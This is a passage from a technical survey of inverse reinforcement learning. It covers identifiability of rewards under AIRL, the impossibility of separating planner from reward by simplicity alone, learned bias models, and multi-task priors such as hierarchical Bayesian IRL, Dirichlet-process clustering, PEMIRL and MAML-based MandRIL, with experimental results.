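Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, trains a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. The classifier scores each step with g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the reward and h accounts for any shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant after successful training.

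This result also requires all states in the environment to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the park, the paving and the lawn are linked because both follow the gate, but the gate and the kiosk are not linked to any other place. The restriction therefore recovers the difference in reward between the paving and the lawn, but leaves the rewards of the gate and the kiosk as undetermined as before. If the pedestrian could also stand still, all four places would be linked, and how long the pedestrian lingered at each would show how their rewards compare.

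This condition is too lenient when outcomes are random. If ice makes either turn equally likely to end on paving or lawn, the two surfaces are still linked, but the pedestrian's choice of turn reveals nothing about them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition. For every non-constant Φ, the choice of action in at least one state must change the expected Φ of the next state.

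Fu and colleagues had an agent learn a reward in a maze where it had to pass a wall on the left, then use that reward in a maze where it had to pass on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With rewards that also depended on actions, the agent took the old route, which was now blocked. In another test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to move forwards after the experimenters shrank and disabled its front legs. With AIRL's state-only reward, it learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an ant trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one that kept its old policy. A rival IRL method scored −43.4 even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states helps only if the learner can find a good reward.

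A state-only reward cannot represent some real preferences, such as those of a taxi driver who dislikes left turns wherever they lead. The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard simulation of a running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The drop was much smaller on the three other benchmarks.

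### Rewards that change rarely or share a few ingredients

A hiker may explore for a while, get thirsty and head for water, and then go home. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by letting the reward differ at every time step. Their test world is a grid of 5 by 5 cells with five actions and 50 steps, so the reward consists of 6,250 numbers. Under the maximum entropy model, complete knowledge of the hiker's policy still leaves 1,250 of them free. Shehab and colleagues select one reward from this set by solving

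minimise the complexity of r, subject to r producing the expert's policy

and they try two measures of complexity.

One choice is the number of *switches*, the times at which the reward changes. Minimising a count like this is usually intractable, but here a greedy algorithm finds the exact minimum in polynomial time. It starts at the last step and extends a stretch backwards for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, then starts a new stretch. The greedy approach works because what happens after a stretch never affects whether one reward can explain it, since shaping that reward by the same amount at every step absorbs any effect of later rewards.

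The other measure is the *rank* of the matrix whose columns are the 50 rewards. If every column is a weighted sum of the same K features, the rank is at most K. Two features would reduce the 6,250 numbers to 350, with 125 for each feature and two weights for each time step. Abbeel and Ng's designer had to name the features, but this method finds them and assumes only that they are few. Minimising rank is also hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is the standard convex substitute.

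The switching prior was tested on ten generated rewards, each with five switches at random times. The adjusted Rand index measured how well the inferred stretches matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random guesses.

| Trajectories | Switches found (true number 5) | Match with the true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
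| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With limited data, the learner can only estimate the policy, so it picks the simplest reward that fits within a margin of error. If the walks spread evenly over the grid, 200,000 trajectories give about 8,000 visits to each cell at each step. For an action that the hiker takes a fifth of the time, the margin on the log probability is then about 0.14. The smallest switches changed rewards by at most 0.1, which is within that margin, so the learner misses them. When data are limited, the prior therefore favours rewards that are too simple, and the learner infers a hiker whose rewards change less than they really do. It may be better to err in this direction, but 200,000 walks in a world of 25 cells is already far more data than most applications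 will have.

Shehab and colleagues tested the low-rank prior with a true reward that combined two features, being at home and being at the water, with weights that drifted at random. They gave the learner the exact policy in an open grid and then used the inferred reward in two new grids. The blocked grid had extra walls, and the sticky grid had cells where every action failed 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the log-likelihood that each policy assigns to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Values closer to zero are better.

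| Policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL (weights drift at random) | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy IRL (one fixed reward) | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward closes 94 per cent of the gap between copying the old policy and knowing the true reward in the blocked grid, and 73 per cent in the sticky one. In the blocked grid, dynamic IRL and maximum entropy IRL both did worse than copying the old policy, even though dynamic IRL was told how the weights drift and maximum entropy IRL was given the true features. But the true reward had rank two by construction, so the experiment measures how much a correct prior helps and doesn't test how often real preferences have low rank.

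### Simplicity when the planner is unknown

Shehab and colleagues use Occam's razor to justify preferring fewer switches. Like the other researchers discussed so far, they assume they know how a reward turns into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the learner drops that assumption and relies on simplicity alone.

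They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. In their argument, the learner knows π perfectly in every state and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

Without a prior, any reward is consistent with the observed policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. A pedestrian who keeps to the paving may like paving and plan well, or may love grass and choose badly every time. Moving the walls of a maze, which let Amin and Singh distinguish between rewards, doesn't help here because the planner can include a mistake that explains the behaviour in each maze. Whatever policy the learner adopts to help, its regret under some candidate reward is at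 least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann add a preference for short descriptions, measured by Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is description length in a programming language. They then construct three degenerate pairs.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
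| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

All three reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, and none of the rewards is any use to someone who wants to help that person do better. The proof that they are nearly as simple as possible has two steps. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for π with one more instruction, "run the planner on the reward", so

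K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of a few lines of code. In the other direction, a program for π becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with a few more lines, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c

Therefore, no compatible pair can be more than 2c bits shorter than a degenerate one. Description length depends on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the argument to languages that express these basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones do.

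The negated reward is even easier to construct. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of its input and then does what p does. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. If (p, R) is the true pair, (−p, −R) describes someone who wants the exact opposite and is perfectly inept at getting it. This adds only two minus signs to the description. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so even a ten-bit difference would mean odds of about a thousand to one. But the difference need not favour the true pair, since "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally short.

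Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a pair that people would find reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain judgments that the policy π does not. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. The policy includes what they would pay, but a reasonable pair must also specify how much of that was bias for each good. Such judgments differ across cultures, and the same person can answer differently when the questions come in another order.

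This is the most contestable step, because if the brain really does contain something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for π may be the true pair itself, which would then tie with the degenerate ones. Simplicity can fall short here and still serve physics well, because a physicist can be content with predictions. A few lines of code could fold the laws of nature into a long list of initial conditions, but the predictions would stay the same. Someone who wants to help a person needs to separate the planner from the reward, because pairs that produce exactly the same actions differ in what would count as an improvement. Even a tie is a problem for that purpose, since it doesn't identify the true pair.

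Other measures of simplicity also fail. Under a measure that penalizes running time, the indifferent planner is still only slightly more complex than π. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial.

The argument depends on being free to change the planner. If the designer fixes the planner as the maximum entropy model, observing a pedestrian take the paving four times in five rules out the zero reward, as before, and also the negated reward, which predicts that the pedestrian will mostly take the lawn. Feature lists, sparse rewards and rare switches can all still help to infer the reward in that setting, but they are only as good as the assumed planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who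 starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random error cannot tell whether this student wanted to finish earlier or later.

### Supplying or learning the planner

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A designer has to build in some of these assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them.

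They sketch one possibility with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Either she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably lacks the tens, or she wants to flatter Bob by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would find her thinking about the cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second. The normative assumption here is that an agent's internal reasoning reveals its goal. Applying it requires knowing what the parts of that reasoning represent, which is much harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

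Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, representing it with a neural network. They simulated 12 demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some were optimal, some short-sighted, some prone to temptation, and some over- or underconfident about risk, with a precise and a noisy version of each type. In one method, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards of 1,000 others. In another, with no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward.

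| Planner | All 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy version of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumed noisily rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learned jointly from an optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, learned jointly from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation, assumed optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

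The row for learning from scratch shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. That learner predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids more accurately than the learner with an optimal start (72.4 per cent against 63.6), but its inferred rewards were almost useless, so good predictions of behaviour are no evidence that a learner has found the right reward.

Shah and colleagues are cautious about the methods that worked. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing exact planning with a network lowers performance by about 11 points, and they judge that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages support learning more than that judgement suggests. The exact planner does very well on precise demonstrators, including most of the biased ones, but very badly on several of the noisy ones, while the learned planners stay above 75 per cent on all 12 demonstrators.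 Real people are noisy, so the learned planner may be the safer choice. However, the demonstrators were simulations, and each had the same bias in every task.

Modeling a person's bias correctly can prevent errors and also let a learner infer more about the reward than it could from a rational person. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational walker moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so a learner can't tell from the move which one the walker prefers. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can infer the preference from the choice.

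Later work has found further limits. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which also uses known rewards to learn how people behave, points out that Shah and colleagues' method can only learn planners that its type of network can produce, and only works in worlds small enough to list every state. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier models of human error assume a policy that stays fixed over time. A newcomer to the park who tries the lawn for a week and then settles on the paving breaks that assumption. A learner that pools all the walks will underestimate how much the newcomer likes the paving.

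## Estimating a prior from several tasks

A designer who writes a prior by hand has to guess what people tend to want, but a learner can estimate the prior from demonstrations of several related tasks. In the usual two-level model, each task's reward function is drawn from an unknown population distribution, and the demonstrations of that task depend on its reward function. The learner estimates the population distribution from the demonstrations of all the tasks, then uses it as the prior for the next task.

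In the park, each pedestrian is a task. The sceptical observer assumed that 90 per cent of people are indifferent between paving and lawn, with 5 per cent preferring each. A more open-minded observer gives equal probability to that assumption and to an opinionated town, where 45 per cent prefer paving, 45 per cent prefer lawn and 10 per cent are indifferent. This observer has records of ten earlier pedestrians, with five walks each. Three of them used the same surface every time, four used the other surface once and three used it twice. Together, these records are about 12 times as probable in the opinionated town, although even one pedestrian's unbroken run of five is only 3.4 times as probable there. If an eleventh pedestrian takes the paving on four walks out of five, the open-minded observer is 86 per cent sure that this pedestrian prefers paving. The sceptic, who ignored the earlier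 pedestrians, is only 13 per cent sure.

The even odds on the two kinds of town are a *hyperprior*, a prior over priors. Someone still has to choose it, but a poor choice does less harm at this level because fifty walks provide evidence about the town, while only five provide evidence about what the eleventh pedestrian wants.

### Hierarchical Bayesian IRL

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) applied this two-level scheme to IRL. The tasks can be different jobs done by one demonstrator, or the same job done by demonstrators with different preferences.

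In their first model, the hyperprior covers both the distribution of rewards and the distribution of a number c, which measures how reliably a demonstrator picks good actions. The probability of action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the demonstrator can expect after taking a and acting optimally from then on. At c = 0 the choice is random, and at high c it is nearly always the best action.

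Doubling every reward and halving c leaves these probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone can't determine the scale of the rewards separately from c. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf fix the scale by requiring the rewards of all states to be non-negative and add up to one. When a task goes on indefinitely, this restriction loses almost no generality, because adding a constant to every reward never changes the best policy and c accounts for the scale.

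A *Dirichlet distribution* is a standard distribution over such budgets, with one positive parameter per state. A state with a larger parameter gets a larger share on average. If all the parameters are small, most of the budget usually goes to a few states, and if all are large and equal, the budget is spread almost evenly. The learner estimates these parameters from many tasks, which shows it which states tend to matter and how concentrated rewards tend to be. Its inductive bias is to expect a new task's budget to be divided much as in earlier tasks.

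The simplest algorithm repeats three steps many times:

1. Draw a population from the hyperprior, meaning a set of Dirichlet parameters and a distribution for c.
2. For each task, draw a reward and a value of c from that population, work out the resulting policy, and calculate how probable the task's demonstration is under it.
3. Multiply these probabilities across all tasks and use the product as the weight of the whole draw.

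The estimated reward for a task is the weighted average of the rewards drawn for it. But a draw gets a high weight only if its rewards fit every task at once. If one random reward in ten fits a given task, only one draw in 10^20 fits twenty tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which makes small changes to its current guess and tends to keep those that improve the fit.

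They consider the formula with c awkward and hard to justify, so their second model replaces it with a prior on how near to optimal the demonstrator is. The learner first infers plausible policies directly from the demonstrations. For each policy and each candidate reward, it computes a loss, which is the most the demonstrator could gain from any state by switching to the best policy. A prior over the size of this loss, ε, expresses how careless demonstrators tend to be. For each value of ε, the learner divides its belief among the rewards under which the policy loses less than ε, in proportion to some base weighting, and then averages over ε.

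Suppose a pedestrian takes the paving four times in five, and the candidate rewards make paving worth 1 more than lawn, the same, or 1 less. The pedestrian's policy falls short of optimal by 0.2, 0 and 0.8 under these rewards. With an equal base weighting and an exponential prior on ε with mean 0.25, the learner assigns a probability of 22 per cent to a preference for paving, 77 per cent to indifference and 1 per cent to a preference for lawn. Indifference is the most probable because every policy is optimal under a flat reward. A designer who uses this model has to choose a base weighting that makes nearly flat rewards rare, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do not specify one.

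The second model handles long demonstrations better. On a five-state chain with plenty of data, it consistently beat a learner that imitated the demonstrator, while the first model's basic sampler converged slowly. The sampling error is also bounded when the list of candidate rewards is finite. At a discount factor of 0.95, sampling 10,000 policies keeps the expected error in a state's value below about 0.7, where values can reach 20.

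In a larger test, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf generated random worlds with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, an earlier Bayesian method that assumed a single shared reward produced better policies than the demonstrators', and the two-level model produced clearly better ones still. As the number of tasks grew, the two-level model improved and the single-reward method slowly got worse. But the rewards came from a two-level Dirichlet model like the learner's, so this test shows that a population can be estimated when its form is known in advance.

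### Penalties for straying from a shared reward

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged the Bayesian calculation intractable even for moderately sized worlds. Their cheaper method keeps one best estimate per task and penalises its distance from the average. For task i, with reward weights θ_i, the learner minimises

−log p(demonstrations of task i | θ_i) + (λ/2) ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

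where θ̄ is the mean of the current weights across all tasks. The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄, and a larger λ makes that prior narrower. It adds only the term λ(θ_i − θ̄) to the maximum entropy gradient.

This stops a learner from concluding that someone who took the paving on all five recorded walks would never walk on the lawn. Suppose the paving is worth 1.39 more than the lawn to the average pedestrian, and λ is 1. The learner then estimates a difference of 2.0 for this pedestrian and predicts that they will take the paving on 88 per cent of future walks.

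Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty on a 9 by 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One reward function rewarded silver, another gold, and another both. The learner received 1,000 trajectories for each of two reward functions and between 1 and 100 for the remaining one, the target. With the penalty, it found a nearly optimal policy after two trajectories in all five runs. Without it, the learner needed at least 50 trajectories even in its best run. A single reward function fitted to all the demonstrations did well only when the target rewarded both metals.

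The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered when data were scarce, and 0.1 worked best. Results varied widely between runs at λ = 0.01 and λ = 1, and Gleave and Habryka suspect that the other two tasks had too much influence at λ = 1. By 20 trajectories, all the settings were close to optimal.

All three tasks used the same map, and the learner estimated a separate reward for each cell. It could therefore learn that a particular cell is bad without learning that lava is bad, and what it learned would not help on a new map. In SpriteWorld, the sprites move between maps, so the reward must be computed from what a cell looks like.

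Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing*, had proposed a similar penalty a year earlier, but they assume that tasks share a baseline reward for every state, which the demonstrator changes as little as possible for each task. A walker's dislike of steep ground, for instance, stays the same while the destination changes. In their experiments on simulated hills, each task had its own goal and up to ten demonstrated paths, and sharing a baseline reward across up to twelve tasks made the inferred rewards significantly more accurate.

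They also compared ways of measuring the distance from the baseline. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, did best on average, and a measure based on entropy did very badly. The Huber loss suits these tasks because a new goal changes only one state's reward, but by a lot, and a purely quadratic loss would penalise that change heavily. Both penalties favour similar rewards, as the Dirichlet model does, but they measure similarity differently.

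The penalty doesn't work well for neural networks, because a small change in some weights can alter the reward greatly while a large change in others hardly affects it. Gleave and Habryka therefore tried to learn a starting point for the reward network that a few steps of adversarial IRL could adapt to each task. They tested this on a car in a valley with a flag on each hill, one worth 100 points and the other worth -100. When the 100-point flag was always on the same side, ordinary adversarial IRL solved the task from a handful of trajectories, so learning from other tasks could help little. When the flags could swap sides between episodes, adversarial IRL failed even with 100 trajectories, and so did the version that learned across tasks.

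Gleave and Habryka attribute the IRL method's failure to the expert sometimes driving left and sometimes right, and they suspect a problem like mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only one kind of picture. They also found that a new policy trained on the inferred reward usually failed, even when the policy trained alongside that reward had done well. A method for learning across tasks can't succeed if the IRL method it uses makes no progress on a single task.

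### A few kinds of reward

An average reward describes a divided population poorly. If half the pedestrians prefer paving and half prefer lawn, the average reward is indifferent between the two, and penalizing distance from it pulls every estimate towards a preference that nobody has. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, assume instead that the population contains a few kinds of reward. The learner sorts trajectories into clusters and fits one reward to each, without being told who produced which trajectory or how many kinds there are.

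Their prior is a *Dirichlet process*, an extension of the Dirichlet distribution to an unlimited number of clusters. After M trajectories, of which n_k belong to cluster k with reward r_k, the prior for a new trajectory's reward is

p(r) = α/(α + M) × p₀(r) + Σ_k n_k/(α + M) × [r = r_k]

The last bracket puts all of a cluster's probability on its reward r_k, and p₀ is a hand-written prior over new rewards. If α = 1 and, of 20 trajectories, 12 have the first reward and 8 have the second, the next trajectory has a 57 per cent chance of having the first reward, a 38 per cent chance of the second and a 5 per cent chance of a new one.

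The sampler alternates between reassigning trajectories and updating rewards. It proposes moving a trajectory to another cluster, possibly a new one, and is more likely to accept the move if that cluster's reward explains the trajectory better. It then adjusts each cluster's reward with a random step biased along the gradient of the posterior.

Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway with three kinds of driver. The table shows how much value an agent loses by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one.

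| Method | Loss on the original drivers | Loss on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL for each trajectory | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Clustering, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| Clustering, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, Gaussian p₀ | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The middle rows show results for an earlier clustering method that needs a maximum number of clusters in advance. Even when given the correct number, three, it found only 2.2 on average and did far worse than no clustering. The Dirichlet process found 3.1. Its advantage depends on having enough data to sort the trajectories into clusters. In a grid world with very few trajectories per agent, it did about as well as treating each trajectory separately.

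This prior helps most when a new person matches an existing cluster exactly. Someone who shares the others' dislike of collisions but prefers a different lane fits none of the clusters, and p₀ contains nothing learned from the other people. Gleave and Habryka criticize clustering in general for the same reason, because it splits the problem into several single-task problems and ignores what the clusters have in common.

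Clustering methods are still in development. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) used a Dirichlet process to sort demonstrations from two kinds of expert on a 10 by 10 grid, with a perfect adjusted Rand index of 1. Maximum entropy IRL was guaranteed to score 0 because it fits one reward to everyone. One person can also have several rewards. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes people sorting onions on a conveyor, who sometimes pick one up to inspect it and sometimes roll the onions over, which is faster but less accurate. Choi and Kim's model allows a person's reward to change between trajectories but not within one.

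### A short code for each task

Many populations vary continuously. Errands in a maze can lead to any point on the floor, so there are no clusters to find, and averaging the goals would send everyone to the middle. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, give each task a short list of numbers, m, called a *latent code* because no one observes it directly. Their method, PEMIRL, trains one reward network for all tasks,

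f(state, action, m)

along with a second network, q(m | τ), that infers the code from a single demonstration τ. For a new task, the learner infers m, fixes it in f, and trains a policy on the resulting reward.

If the code has three numbers, the rewards that f can produce for a 400-cell map form a surface of at most three dimensions in a 400-dimensional space. The inductive bias is that tasks differ in only a few ways. Earlier tasks determine the surface's shape, so one demonstration only has to locate the new task on it.

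PEMIRL learns a reward function f that takes a latent code as input. For a new task, it infers the code and keeps f fixed, so its learned prior gives no probability to rewards that f can't produce from some code. If no code fits the new task, further demonstrations can't correct the reward. By contrast, Choi and Kim's prior keeps some probability for a new kind of reward, and a Gaussian penalty has less influence as evidence accumulates.

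PEMIRL builds on adversarial IRL and keeps its division of f into a reward for states and a shaping term, but makes both depend on m. It doesn't require demonstrations labelled by task. Without labels, the networks can ignore m. Suppose half the pedestrians take the paving four times in five and the other half take the lawn four times in five. A policy that chooses at random reproduces the pooled walks exactly. If the classifier that compares the policy's walks with the recorded ones also ignores m, it finds no difference, and training can settle on a reward that is equal for both surfaces.

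Yu and colleagues prevent this by rewarding *mutual information*, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the code that produced it:

I(m; τ) = average of [log p(m | τ) − log p(m)]

This mutual information is zero if the policy ignores m. If m identifies the two kinds of pedestrian, each walk carries 0.28 bits about m. The true p(m | τ) is too hard to compute, so the learner uses the inference network q instead. In each round of training, the learner infers a code m from a recorded demonstration, generates new trajectories with that code, and checks how well q can recover the code from them. It then adjusts f to raise the reward of trajectories from which the code is easy to recover, relative to others generated from the same code. The classifier keeps the trajectories close to real demonstrations. The learner samples codes by inferring them from randomly chosen demonstrations,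 so no one has to specify their distribution.

PEMIRL had no clear advantage over imitation when the environment stayed the same. In a maze with new goals, it scored −7.37, while a policy that copied demonstrations with the help of a code scored −6.68 (higher is better). The differences appeared when Yu and colleagues repeated Fu and colleagues' tests with a moved barrier and a disabled ant.

| Learner | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
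|---|---|---|
| Copied policy with a code | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| PEMIRL, policy from training | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| Adversarial IRL without a code, new policy | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| PEMIRL, new policy | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

New policies trained on PEMIRL's reward closed 85 per cent of the gap between adversarial IRL and the expert in the maze, and 56 per cent for the ant. Adversarial IRL without a code learned an average reward that suited none of the goals. PEMIRL's own policy also failed, so the benefit came from training a new one. In the maze, this took 5.4 million simulated steps, compared with 4 million on the true reward.

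The maze result is better evidence for a learned prior because it used 100 training tasks and 30 new ones. The ant had only two tasks, forwards and backwards, so the demonstration only had to identify which of these two known directions was wanted.

Further maze tests support the mutual-information term. Removing it lowered the score from −14.13 to −39.24, which is worse than the score with no code. The length of the code mattered less. Codes of one, three and five numbers scored −10.58, −14.13 and −15.41, so the one-number code did best, although Yu and colleagues give the true number as three. A single number can do well because a flexible network can produce varied rewards from it. The three-number version scored five points below the main result in what should be the same test, so small differences between these figures mean little.

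### Codes for behaviour and codes for skills

*SMILe* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) also conditions one model on an encoding of the demonstrations, but its policy learns to reproduce the expert's behaviour by visiting the same states and taking the same actions. The training signal comes from a classifier that keeps changing as the policy improves. The shared structure therefore lies in how experts behave, and there is no separate reward to reuse in a changed environment. As in PEMIRL, the bias is towards few directions of variation.

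SMILe trains its encoder jointly with the classifier, without a mutual-information term. Its training demonstrations are grouped by task, and the classifier receives an expert's steps together with an encoding of the same task. The classifier can therefore become more accurate by learning which behaviour belongs to which task. The policy takes the encoding as input, but training the policy does not update the encoder.

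Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues compared SMILe with a method that copies the expert's actions directly and uses the same kind of encoder. With four demonstrations per training task, a simulated cheetah missed new target speeds by 0.18 on average under SMILe and 0.93 under copying. SMILe can also combine several demonstrations. In one test, an ant had to learn from one to eight demonstrations how to sort pairs of vectors, showing its answer by walking to one of two places. SMILe was right 68 per cent of the time, while copying did no better than chance. SMILe also adapted to walkers with altered bodies, but for this it had trained on 50 such bodies and saw an expert demonstration from each new one, whereas PEMIRL received no demonstration from the changed environment.

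*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) adds a second code to the one that describes the task. The second code is chosen afresh at every step and describes the current skill, such as moving left or opening a microwave. The method also assumes that long tasks reuse a few skills. On kitchen tasks made of four subtasks in different orders, it scored 353 out of 400 with the task code and 84 without it. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends PEMIRL to large crowds of agents, where the reward also depends on what everyone else is doing.

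PEMIRL and SMILe need both demonstrations and a simulator for their training tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that recordings of robots cleaning many rooms may exist even when nobody can recreate the rooms. Their method needs only the recordings and access to the new task's environment. It trains a classifier to detect whether a step fits the task shown in a demonstration, and adds a reward for moving back towards states the expert visited. Across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, it succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for PEMIRL. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's low score to the demands of training across tasks within a fixed budget, so the comparison mostly measures efficiency. In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four helped, but increasing it to eight did not help further.

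### Codes tested on real ships

In most of these experiments, the researchers built the differences between tasks into the simulation. Real demonstrators may behave differently simply because their circumstances differ. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. The learner predicted each ship's next direction from its position, its destination, the ice and weather, and nine facts about the ship. The researchers compared a linear reward and a neural reward, each shared by all ships, with the same neural reward given an eight-number code for each ship, inferred from three of its voyages.

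The table shows the typical probability that a model gave to an unseen ship's actual move, converted from the model's prediction scores. The last column shows how often a new policy trained on the finished reward reached its destination.

| Model | Probability of actual move | Destination reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15% | 9% |
| Linear reward for all ships | 17% | 18% |
| Neural reward for all ships | 23% | 59% |
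| Neural reward with a code per ship | 20% | 59% |
| Adversarial IRL in its standard form, no code | 24% | 81% |
| Original PEMIRL software, with codes | 28% | 35% |

The coded reward improved on the linear one because of its neural network, so comparing only those two would have made the code seem responsible for the improvement. With the same network, adding the code made predictions worse and did not improve new policies. The original PEMIRL software complicates this result because it predicted best of all the reward-learning methods. But it differs from the other models in more than the code, and its rewards were unreliable for training new policies, with success rates that varied widely between runs.

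The reward network did use the code, as mutual information is meant to ensure. Changing the code alone altered the reward 60 per cent as much as changing all the inputs. However, the code largely repeated facts about the ship that were already among the network's inputs, and a simple linear model could partly recover those facts from the code. Even when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues removed those facts from the inputs of all the models, the shared reward still predicted better.

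They recommend checking, before adding a code, whether demonstrators still differ after accounting for their observable circumstances. Here, the variation in speed between ships was 3.66 times the variation within ships, but only 0.44 times after adjusting for route. The check is incomplete in this case because the ships differed most in speed, and the models chose only direction. A code might still help a learner that also has to choose speeds.

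## Learning a starting point for the reward

A learner that describes each task with a short code can only produce rewards that correspond to some code. Another approach lets every weight of the reward network change for a new task and uses earlier tasks to learn where those weights should start. If the learner takes only a few small gradient steps on the new demonstrations, the weights stay near their starting values, so those values act as a prior. Xu and colleagues used this approach in MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning). MandRIL adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method for learning starting weights that Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017.

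Gleave and Habryka had tried a similar approach with adversarial IRL, which could not solve the harder of their test tasks even when it learned each task separately. MandRIL uses the maximum entropy model with an exact planner, which is more dependable but restricts the method to small environments.

### Two loops

MandRIL needs several demonstrations of each training task. Write θ for the starting weights and L_i for the maximum entropy loss on task i. Training repeats four steps:

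1. Pick a batch of training tasks.
2. For each task, draw a few demonstrations and take a gradient step of size a from the start: θ_i = θ − a∇L_i(θ).
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θ_i on other demonstrations of the same task.
4. Add up these held-out losses over the batch and move θ slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Step 2 is the inner loop, and the other steps form the outer loop. The learner uses the adapted weights only to test the starting point, then discards them. It tests on held-out demonstrations because a starting point that lets one update memorise a particular route would look excellent on the demonstrations used for that update.

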